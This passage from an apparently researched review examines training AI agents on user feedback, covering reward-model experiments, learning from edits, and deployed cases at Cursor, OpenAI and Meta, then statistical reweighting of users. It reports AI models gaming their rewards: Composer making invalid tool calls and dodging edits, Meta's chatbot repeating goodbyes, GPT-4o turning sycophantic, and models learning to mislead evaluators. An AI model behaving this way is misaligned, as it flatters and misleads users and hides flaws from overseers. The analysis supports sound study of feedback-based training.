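The three then re-ran the version with a general reward model, using the full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

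Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and recruited no human evaluators, so wrong answers may still have become more convincing. They did not re-run the programming experiment, but they also found problems with it. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged the dense code that people struggled to read.

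Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, since busy people can't check long documents either. That argument supports the reward model better than it supports the cut-down stories, because users do keep edits they haven't read, but a coding agent can normally open the files it needs. The corrected experiment is probably the better guide to agents that can find the right answer. It suggests that a general reward model based on human preferences can train agents to answer correctly when it has enough information to identify correct answers.

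The general worry has support beyond these experiments. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' reactions can teach a model to mislead users, and say this has already happened in deployed products. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which preference data can lead a model to agree with users more.

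### Learning from what users change

A user who corrects an edit gives the developer an example of better work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses two main ways to use such corrections. The developer can train the model to imitate the user's final version, or use direct preference optimisation to make it prefer the final version to its own first attempt.

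Their theory assumes that edits tend to improve the work. If $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the chance that a user changes response $y$ to $y'$ in context $x$, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal model, then

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}.$$

Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal model is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, then users are three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. They also assume that every user has at least some chance $\gamma$ of reaching the best response in a single edit. They prove that, under these assumptions, edits close at least a share $\gamma$ of the gap between the original responses and the ideal. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, imitating the edits is guaranteed to close only a tenth of the gap.

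To test this, they had Qwen3-32B play users who edited summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. Each user had several style preferences. *Strong* users edited the text to satisfy all of them, while *weak* users picked only a few to satisfy each time. The researchers trained separate models on each kind of user, then tested all the models with strong users. The table shows how much editing the responses still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

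| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the final version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the final version | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on weak users' edits worked surprisingly well. For summaries, combining the two methods gave about 80% of the improvement that strong users' edits did. For emails, preference training worked equally well with either group. But the best method depended on the task and the users, and imitating weak users' summaries brought almost no improvement. Misra and colleagues therefore also kept several trained models and chose between them after release, based on how much users edited each model's output. This approach had the smallest worst-case shortfall.

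If a user leaves a response unedited, imitation treats it as a perfect example, just as accept-only fine-tuning does. In preference training, the example has no effect because the original and final versions are identical. Preference training should therefore be safer for a company with many users who don't check responses carefully, but the model would also learn nothing from responses that careful users left unedited because they were right.

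These weak users had the same goals as the strong users but edited less. None changed correct work into flawed work. The formula assumes a balance between edits that would make such changes unlikely, but novices who prefer polish to correctness would break that assumption. The experiment also never mixed strong and weak users in one training set.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the code that real developers ended up with. After a request for a suggestion in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding product, Echo tracks the gap to be filled until the developer moves on, then treats the code there as the right answer. Another model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and filters remove errors and unsafe code, such as passwords written into a program. The team fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 of these examples.

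Over five months, as the team refined the process, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, the rate was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the one trained with Echo. This is good evidence that developers at one company can teach a model to make suggestions that outsiders also want.

The gain in acceptance may overstate the gain in quality. The model's share of all code written at Tencent Cloud rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so it was probably making fewer or shorter suggestions. The training encouraged both, since the team shortened the training examples so that a user could check them in seconds and added blank examples to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

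Echo assumes that users feel responsible for the result and so correct flawed code. Dong and colleagues didn't test this assumption or compare developers by skill. Because they judged the model mainly by acceptance, they also couldn't tell whether it had learned to write flaws that developers miss. Their filters would probably overlook a boundary error like the one nearly all participants left in place in the experiment on silent defects. They acknowledge that a developer's final code may be a quick workaround.

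### Learning from what users say

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message in a conversation as the training signal. They show the model the original request again, this time together with the user's later message, and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer. For token $y_i$, the signal is

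$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely in hindsight. Their signal is then negative, and training discourages them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares its answers with another model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead raised the win rate to 50.7% but lowered the score on hard prompts to 13.4. The model therefore learned something from ordinary users even without filtering,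 though its maths and coding may have become slightly worse.

Users who change the subject have little effect on training, because an unrelated message barely alters the probabilities. The method can't learn from users who leave, so the researchers had to drop about 6,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations because they had no second message from the user.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the hidden preferences of whoever is talking to the model, which would include a novice's taste for polish. They didn't separate users by skill, and they warn that the method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback. It also learns fast. After 50 interactions with one simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. That speed is useful for personalisation,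 but it could give a very active user a lot of influence over a shared model.

The system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) interviews non-experts instead of asking them to judge finished work. It asks someone who wants a website mostly multiple-choice questions, then writes a requirements document. Users can answer that they don't know or don't care. In the training experiment, a language model played the non-expert, and the model asking the questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost more reward when a larger share of the answers were "don't care".

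Training on the non-expert's feedback alone raised the share of the user's true requirements that the document met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards from an automated expert that knew the requirements raised it to 55.9%. Training covered only two of the document's five parts. On the other three, the non-expert's feedback alone lowered the average from 50.0% to 48.7%. When a different model wrote the document, that average rose from 60.6% to 61.4%, so both changes on the untrained parts could be noise.

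The approach assumes that users know what they want and can tell when a question is irrelevant to it, which is easier than spotting a security flaw. But Zhou and colleagues trained with only one type of user. Their human study had one non-expert participant and ten cases, and it tested the interview system rather than the training method.

### Mixing clear and unclear users

Echo and the study of real conversations presumably included people with very different skills, but neither measured the effect of the mix. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix directly in *Not Every User Says It All*, although their weak users were poor communicators rather than poor judges. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on retail and booking tasks, using another model as the customer. To create weak users, they randomly replaced about a fifth or two fifths of the sentences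 in the customer's replies with the word "inaudible". The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so user approval could not distort it.

On the retail tasks, the larger model trained with clear users succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear users and 41.2% with the weakest ones. A model trained with the weakest users succeeded 47.1% of the time with clear users and 39.2% with the weakest. On the booking tasks, the two models were almost equal. Training on a mixture of users, or making users gradually less clear, didn't improve success with weak users by more than the normal variation between runs.

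Giving weak users more weight in the training data therefore won't necessarily make an agent serve them better, even with a perfect reward. Changing the training method did help. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what it needed and what was missing, then compared different attempts that had reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, the smaller model trained this way succeeded with the weakest users 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% under the standard method.

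### From simulated users to a deployed agent

A simulated user's judgments depend on the researcher's instructions and the underlying model. Simulations can therefore show how training on a particular pattern of feedback affects an agent, but not how common that pattern is among real users. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of gameable users is plausible, which seems right for therapy-like chats. It is less clear for coding agents, because the experiments with real users mostly found people who miss flaws, not people who prefer flawed work.

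Simulated users can also behave in ways their designers didn't intend. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) illustrates this with deliberately faulty simulators. One approves broken work and politely moves on to the next request. Another treats a real user's annoyance with an earlier agent as a permanent trait, so it keeps demanding corrections however good the new agent is. In a training experiment, the first would look like a user who barely checks the work and the second like a very strict one, even if the real users were neither.

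Using a smaller model to simulate a less capable user doesn't solve this. Bao and colleagues trained agents with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, but after eight passes the reverse was true.

The trained models were small too, with at most 30 billion parameters. It isn't clear how greater capability would affect the results. A stronger agent can more often earn approval by doing the work properly, as the corrected story experiment suggests. But it may also be better at working out who is judging it and at producing flaws that person won't notice.

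The largest gap in these experiments is long tasks. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than with one or two. A deployed coding agent may take hundreds of steps before the user reacts. By then its context contains far more evidence of the user's skill, and a single click is the only feedback on all of that work.

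## Deployed products trained on user reactions

Companies that train on live users' reactions draw on a far more varied group than the simulated users in experiments, and they usually test each new model before release. Cursor has described training two products on users' reactions, and OpenAI and Meta have each described one. All four models shifted towards what users' reactions rewarded, and in three cases the company also found behaviour it didn't want. The companies have revealed much more about how they turned reactions into rewards than about who the users were.

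| Product | Signal | Whose reactions count | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (code completion) | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Developers who see suggestions | Direct reward |
| Cursor Composer (coding agent) | Reactions to edits and replies | Developers using the current version | Direct reward |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to rate a reply | One reward among several |
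| Meta AI (chatbot) | Heart emoji | Users who choose to add a heart | Reward model, alongside helpfulness and safety |

None of the companies reports giving some users' reactions more weight than others', or training separately on different kinds of user.

### Learning when to show a suggestion

Tab predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues train it with a *policy gradient* method, which lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Each update follows

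$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The average runs over requests, not people, so heavy users count for more.

The formula holds only for data from the current model, so Cursor must release each version before calculating the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for about 30 million requests, but they come from whoever is working at that time of day. Copilot users accepted more completions outside working hours, so successive Cursor updates may reflect groups with different standards. These differences should partly even out over a day.

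Under the simplified reward described earlier, showing a suggestion pays when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. If users accept correct suggestions with probability $a$ and flawed ones with probability $b$, the model should show a suggestion when its chance of being correct is above

$$\frac{0.25-b}{a-b}.$$

With some invented acceptance rates, the effect of leniency is large:

| Users | Accept correct suggestions | Accept flawed suggestions | Chance of being correct needed |
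|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 36% |
| 10 points more lenient | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| 20 points more lenient | 80% | 25% | 0% |

All three groups have the same discernment, 55 points. But with the most lenient group, any suggestion that might be right is worth showing.

GitHub Copilot seems to have used a lower threshold. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features and hid suggestions scoring below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the strict users in the table would have seen suggestions with an 18% chance of being correct, as the somewhat more lenient group does under Cursor's threshold. One of the features was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so Copilot may have shown more doubtful suggestions to people who often accepted them.

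Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that users would have rejected. This is an improvement for people who dislike interruptions, and Jackson and colleagues report no unwanted side effects. But they don't report whether the accepted suggestions were correct or stayed in the code.

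### An agent retrained several times a day

Composer carries out whole tasks, so its users react to larger pieces of work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with the current version, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch serious regressions before releasing the new version. The full cycle takes about five hours.

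Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure. Cassano says that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output, but the company keeps the details of the reward secret. Dzhulgakov points out that engineers can compare 16 or even 128 of the model's attempts at a simulated task, while a real user reacts to only one.

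A good reaction to a single attempt could mean good work, an easy task or a lenient user. These differences average out over many interactions, and Jackson and colleagues say that the noisy signal requires large batches of data. But more data doesn't correct for the kinds of flaws that most users overlook. It only makes it clearer that those flaws don't worsen users' reactions.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model was also 10.3% faster, which alone could have prevented some complaints.

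The rise in persistent edits is as ambiguous as a rise in acceptance. If 70% of edits were correct before, and users kept 90% of correct edits and 50% of flawed ones, the rise could mean that 74% of edits are now correct. It could also mean that flaws are harder to spot, so users now keep 56% of flawed edits. The fall in complaints fits either explanation, because people don't complain about flaws they miss.

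The test covered only people using Auto, which lets Cursor choose the model. Developers with strong opinions about models probably choose one themselves more often, so the test may have left out some of Cursor's most demanding users. But some experts surely use Auto for convenience or to save money.

A few Cursor users may supply much of the data used to train Composer. Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026) reports that the top 1% of users produce 46 times as much code as the median user. If Composer's rewards roughly follow the amount of code, each of these heavy users has as much influence on training as 46 typical ones.

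Unhappy users also drop out of the data. Cassano says that people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it, which is why Cursor first trains Composer in simulation until it is good enough to release. The problem can continue in a milder form after release, because developers who find Composer careless can switch to another company's model without leaving the editor, and Composer is then trained on feedback from those who stay.

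Business decisions can also change which users supply the training feedback. IDC (2026) reports that after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026. Developers who relied on those models could bring their own access keys, switch to another model or leave Cursor. Any of these choices might change whose reactions train Composer, even if Composer stayed the same.

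### Whether real users are hard to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes it harder for a model to get away with exploiting the reward. In simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score. Real users with work to do are "less forgiving", so each attempt becomes something like a bug report.

In the first case, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

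In the second, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk of the reward always gave Composer an incentive to edit less. Its editing rate fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

Engineers caught the second problem by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention users reporting either problem. Still, the example is mildly reassuring about Composer's users. Avoiding risky edits raised Composer's reward only because bad edits were penalized. If those penalties came from users' reactions, a fair number of users must have been catching the bad edits. If users had kept every edit, asking questions would have lowered Composer's reward.

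The argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. The reward plausibly does this for flaws that users notice quickly, but Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and some flaws take weeks to surface. Users can't react to flaws they haven't noticed, and even advanced programmers missed many of the silent defects in the earlier experiment.

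Cursor's tests before release could catch some flaws that users miss, if the tests check for them. Small declines in quality might still go undetected. With a new version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 140 in a month. If it compares each version only with the previous one, declines too small to detect individually could add up to a substantial one.

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This is probably true when an app doesn't start, but it is less convincing for hidden flaws, since a complete result contains more code for the user to check.

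Cursor also uses training methods that don't depend on users' reactions. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says it corrects individual mistakes in a long run, such as a call to the wrong tool. It inserts a hint where the mistake occurred and trains the model towards the choices the model makes with the hint. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits a later model's improvement, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. The announcement doesn't mention user reactions, although Cursor may still use them. Companies that rely more on tasks with checkable results would probably depend less on what users notice.

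### Good ratings for a sycophantic model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in a test, but it made the model *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI judged the update a mistake and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

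According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because the changes were combined in one update, the incident can't show how much the ratings contributed.

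The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test used aggregate measures, including ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures can hide harm to a minority of users, as in the experiment with gameable users.

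Thumbs-up ratings are explicit judgements, so the incident isn't direct evidence about implicit signals. The ratings also overrepresent people with strong opinions, because users choose whether to give them. Kept edits avoid this self-selection, but counting every edit a user doesn't undo as approved may overrepresent inattentive users.

Two of the problems would apply equally to implicit signals. The first is that adding a reward based on user reactions reduces the relative influence of existing rewards, so rewarding a coding agent for edits that users keep could weaken the effect of a reward for passing hidden tests. The second, noted earlier, is that the release test relied on the same kinds of reaction as the training.

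The incident is weaker evidence that the feedback came from unrepresentative users. The A/B test measured patterns of use, including those of people who never rate anything, so the sycophantic model's appeal probably wasn't limited to frequent raters. If most users liked it, reweighting the feedback to count each person equally wouldn't have prevented the release. Users' immediate reactions conflicted with OpenAI's intended standard, its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

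After the incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let experts' concerns block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it might add an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. Those volunteers would be another self-selected group, but they may be more willing to criticise than ordinary users and so notice problems earlier.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

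Meta's engineers chose the heart emoji as a signal partly because it predicted whether new users would return. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day feedback had a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Their analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who liked it more might both send more hearts and come back. A signal that predicts whether users return also doesn't necessarily identify correct answers, and the reward model trained on hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

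Hearts were concentrated in conversations about emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to end a chat on a warm note. Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence that some uses of a product produce many more positive signals than others. But Han and colleagues break down their results by type of conversation, not by type of user.

They then compared three versions of the model in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. Helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the table, helpfulness is the average score from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements.

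| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The weight on helpfulness stayed the same, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% in the version with the most weight on hearts. OpenAI believes something similar happened to its main reward signal.

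The increase in goodbyes was *reward hacking*, meaning the model found a way to earn reward without doing what the designers intended. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The model learned to end conversations unnecessarily, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

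These goodbyes can't explain most of the 28% gain. An extra 2.1% of replies containing "bye", each twice as likely to get a heart, would raise total hearts by only about 2%. The rest probably came mainly from a more cheerful tone, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Many users evidently enjoyed that tone, so calling the whole increase a trick would be unfair.

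A few heavy users could also have made the result look more certain than it was. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random, but calculated statistical significance as if every prompt were independent. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The two trained versions received about 1,097 and 1,280. If each person who sent hearts had sent two, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant. The larger gain would remain significant until each person had sent about nine, so it is probably real.

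To reduce reward hacking, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also meets a minimum helpfulness score. This would prevent a problem with weighted sums, where a charming reply can get enough reward from hearts to offset being less helpful. The remedy is sensible, but it depends on a helpfulness score that accounts for flaws users overlook.

### Faulty rewards and unrepresentative users

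Some of these failures would have occurred even if every user had been a perfect judge, which points to a flaw in the reward rather than a problem with the users. Composer would still have learned to make broken tool calls, because Cursor discarded those examples no matter who the user was. The needless clarifying questions also came from the rules of the reward. GPT-4o's sycophancy depended on the users, since perfect judges wouldn't have rewarded flattery. Meta's goodbyes resulted from both the reward and the users, because the reward model credited particular words with hearts that people sent out of habit at the end of conversations.

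Users' poor judgement can contribute to a failure even when the company listened to a representative mix of users. To show that the mix was at fault, a company would have to weight reactions to match the target population and get a different result. None of the three companies has published such a comparison, although all of them run A/B tests that could supply part of it. They could recalculate a test with each user counted once, then separately for newcomers and long-standing users, and check whether the same model wins each time. This would detect a skewed mix, but not flaws that every group misses.

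Tencent's Echo adjusts the mix of events rather than the mix of users. Dong and colleagues give less weight to edits to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as large pasted blocks, so that the model being trained doesn't learn individual users' quirks. This should limit the influence of odd behaviour. However, an expert's unusual but correct fix could get just as low a probability, and a common beginner's mistake might get a high one.

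Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would come closer to separating users. They say training on real interactions suits this because the data come from specific populations. But a model that can adapt to one organisation can also adapt to whichever users dominate a pooled dataset. Dividing users by organisation would help Composer learn each company's coding conventions, but it would still mix feedback from careful and careless reviewers within each company.

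## Reweighting and stratifying by user type

A company can correct a skewed pool of signals by changing how much weight each user's signals get. This takes little extra work because it needs no new feedback. The simplest versions need only a record of who sent each signal, but stronger versions also need information about the users and the target population.

Each method replaces the pooled objective with a weighted one,

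$$J_w(y)=\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,p_i(y),$$

where user $i$ sends $n_i$ signals, accepts output $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$, and has weight $w_i$ on each signal. The pooled signal sets every weight to 1. In training, engineers can multiply each example's effect on the model by its weight, or draw examples in proportion to the weights.

### Counting users and capping their signals

Setting $w_i=1/n_i$ makes each user count once, however much they use the agent. In the invented example with novices who like polished work, this lowers the acceptance rate of flawed work from 62% to 42%, well below the 60% for correct work, and the company doesn't need to know which users are novices.

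But a person who clicked once, perhaps by accident, then has as much influence as someone with 500 considered reactions. A cap is a compromise. If the company counts at most $c$ signals per user, the weight is

$$w_i=\min(1,\;c/n_i).$$

Suppose each expert in the example sends 10 signals and each novice sends 50. A cap of 40 would leave correct and flawed work tied, and any lower cap would put correct work ahead.

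Recommendation systems have used this idea for years. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system that suggests videos on YouTube. According to the blogger hardikp's *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the system trained on a fixed number of examples per user, which kept a small group of very active users from dominating training and improved live results.

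Caps are also common in privacy research, where they limit how much a published statistic can reveal about one person. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) takes the average over all records as its target, so any change the cap makes to that average is an error. For a related method, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) shows that this error shrinks in proportion to $1/c$ and is smaller when users are alike. A company could use the link between error and user similarity as a test. If an A/B test's result barely changes under a much tighter cap, heavy and light users are probably reacting the same way.

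The company also has to choose which signals to keep. The Claude Code testers became less vigilant as a session went on, so keeping the first few signals of each session would favour moments when people are alert. That might suit training, but a random selection would better represent ordinary use.

Caps can also discard valuable data. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) proposes giving extra weight to very active users with unusual tastes, so that a recommender doesn't promote only what is already popular. A coding agent's heaviest users might likewise supply nearly all the feedback on a rare programming language.

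### Light users missing from short samples

Counting users equally helps only with users who appear in the data. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the chat assistant in Google's internal code editor, sampled 372 users instead of sampling requests. But it first excluded everyone with ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, a threshold based on the median. Presumably about half the users, including any who tried the assistant briefly and left, could not be selected.

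Short tests unintentionally exclude light users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on a given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up about two thirds of the sample even if each user counted only once.

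Someone who uses a product with probability $p$ each day has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of appearing in a $k$-day test. If $p$ is 0.2, that chance is 20% for a one-day test and 67% for a five-day test. In the model that Wang, Gupta and colleagues analyse, the test overstates the effect of a change by a proportion of roughly $f(0)/k$, where $f(0)$ is the density of users who almost never use the product. Doubling the test's length therefore only halves the bias.

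They correct for this with the *jackknife*, an old statistical technique. The analyst estimates the effect from all $k$ days, giving $\hat\Delta$, then repeats the calculation $k$ times with a different day left out each time, and averages the results to get $\bar\Delta$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{jack}}=k\hat\Delta-(k-1)\bar\Delta.$$

Dropping a day makes the bias slightly larger, so comparing the estimates with and without that day shows how much bias to subtract. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average bias from 0.022 to −0.002. When the simulated users also reacted more strongly to the change while it was new, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

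The method assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people use the product. A noticeably better or worse agent could easily break that assumption, so Wang, Gupta and colleagues recommend checking whether both groups are active on the same number of days.

Heavy-user bias should be especially strong in products that retrain quickly. A batch collected over a few hours, as at Cursor, will miss most people who open the agent once a week. These users appear across many batches, but only in proportion to their use.

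### Keeping strata separate

If a company has some information about its users, it can report results for each type of user instead of averaging them. The pooled acceptance rates in the example, 60% and 62%, look nearly tied. Separate rates would show that experts prefer correct work by 40 points and novices prefer flawed work by 15. Reporting them is a good first step because the company can do it without deciding how much each group should count, but training a single shared model still requires combining the two groups' feedback.

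In May 2026, GitHub gave its customers a way to stratify Copilot users. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) describes sorting users into phases according to the products they used on at least two of the last 28 days. Administrators can then see average acceptance activity per user in each phase. This separates kinds of user but doesn't limit heavy users' influence, because a few very active people can still raise the average for their phase.

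The phases also reflect which products people use, not how skilled they are. The "code first" phase combines code completion with the editor's agent mode. At Cursor, junior developers accepted more from completion and senior developers accepted more from the agent, so a combined figure could hide both patterns.

Strata based on current use are also a problem because the agent's quality affects who is in them. If developers who dislike GitHub's agents go back to code completion, they leave the "agent first" phase, and the developers who remain look more satisfied. Cynthia and colleagues avoided this by classifying developers according to their contributions before coding agents arrived.

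### Restoring the target mix

*Post-stratification* combines the strata in the proportions of the target population instead of the proportions in the log:

$$\hat p(y)=\sum_g \pi_g\,\hat p_g(y),$$

where $\hat p_g(y)$ is the acceptance rate in group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the target population. This is the same as giving every signal from the group a weight of $\pi_g/s_g$, where $s_g$ is the group's share of signals.

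In the example, novices are 40% of the target population but send 77% of signals, so each of their signals gets a weight of 0.52. Experts are 60% of the target population but send 23% of signals, so each of theirs gets a weight of 2.6. With these weights, flawed work scores 42%. Counting each user once gave the same score because the recorded users already had the right mix. If the product had attracted too few experts, only post-stratification would correct for that.

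The best-known demonstration is an election poll. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used about 750,000 responses from 346,000 people on the Xbox gaming platform, collected in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

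The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Most cells had few respondents or none, so a *multilevel regression* estimated each cell's opinion partly from similar cells. They then weighted the cells using exit polls from 2008. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. Even among women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare on Xbox, they estimated his share at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

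This is strong evidence that a very skewed sample can be useful, but the pollsters had advantages that an agent company usually lacks. Wang and colleagues asked about party and past vote, which predict votes extremely well, and they asked before each person's first poll so that later opinions couldn't affect the answers. They also knew the make-up of the electorate. A company rarely knows how skilled its users are, let alone how skilled its target population is. Finally, a voter's answer is what a poll tries to measure. Post-stratification can estimate how often novices in general would accept a piece of code, but it can't show whether the code works.

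Gelman, who worked on the Xbox study, has also found that much of the movement in polls comes from changes in who responds, because supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more willing to answer. Trends in an agent's feedback could mislead in the same way after an update. If the novices in the example liked the update and doubled their use, the pooled acceptance rate of flawed work would rise from 62% to 68% without anybody changing their standards.

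Research on coding agents has used post-stratification, but not yet to balance users. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures how much agents leave out when they report on their work. The sampling had favoured important facts, so the researchers reweighted 20 strata defined by the type and importance of each fact. The weights ranged from 0.88 to 2.38, and applying them raised the measured gaps by less than one percentage point in the main sample. Like GitHub's phases and the Google study, this work is about measurement and does not change how a model is trained.

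### What reweighting costs

Unequal weights usually make an estimate noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer signals. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted signals that would be just as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

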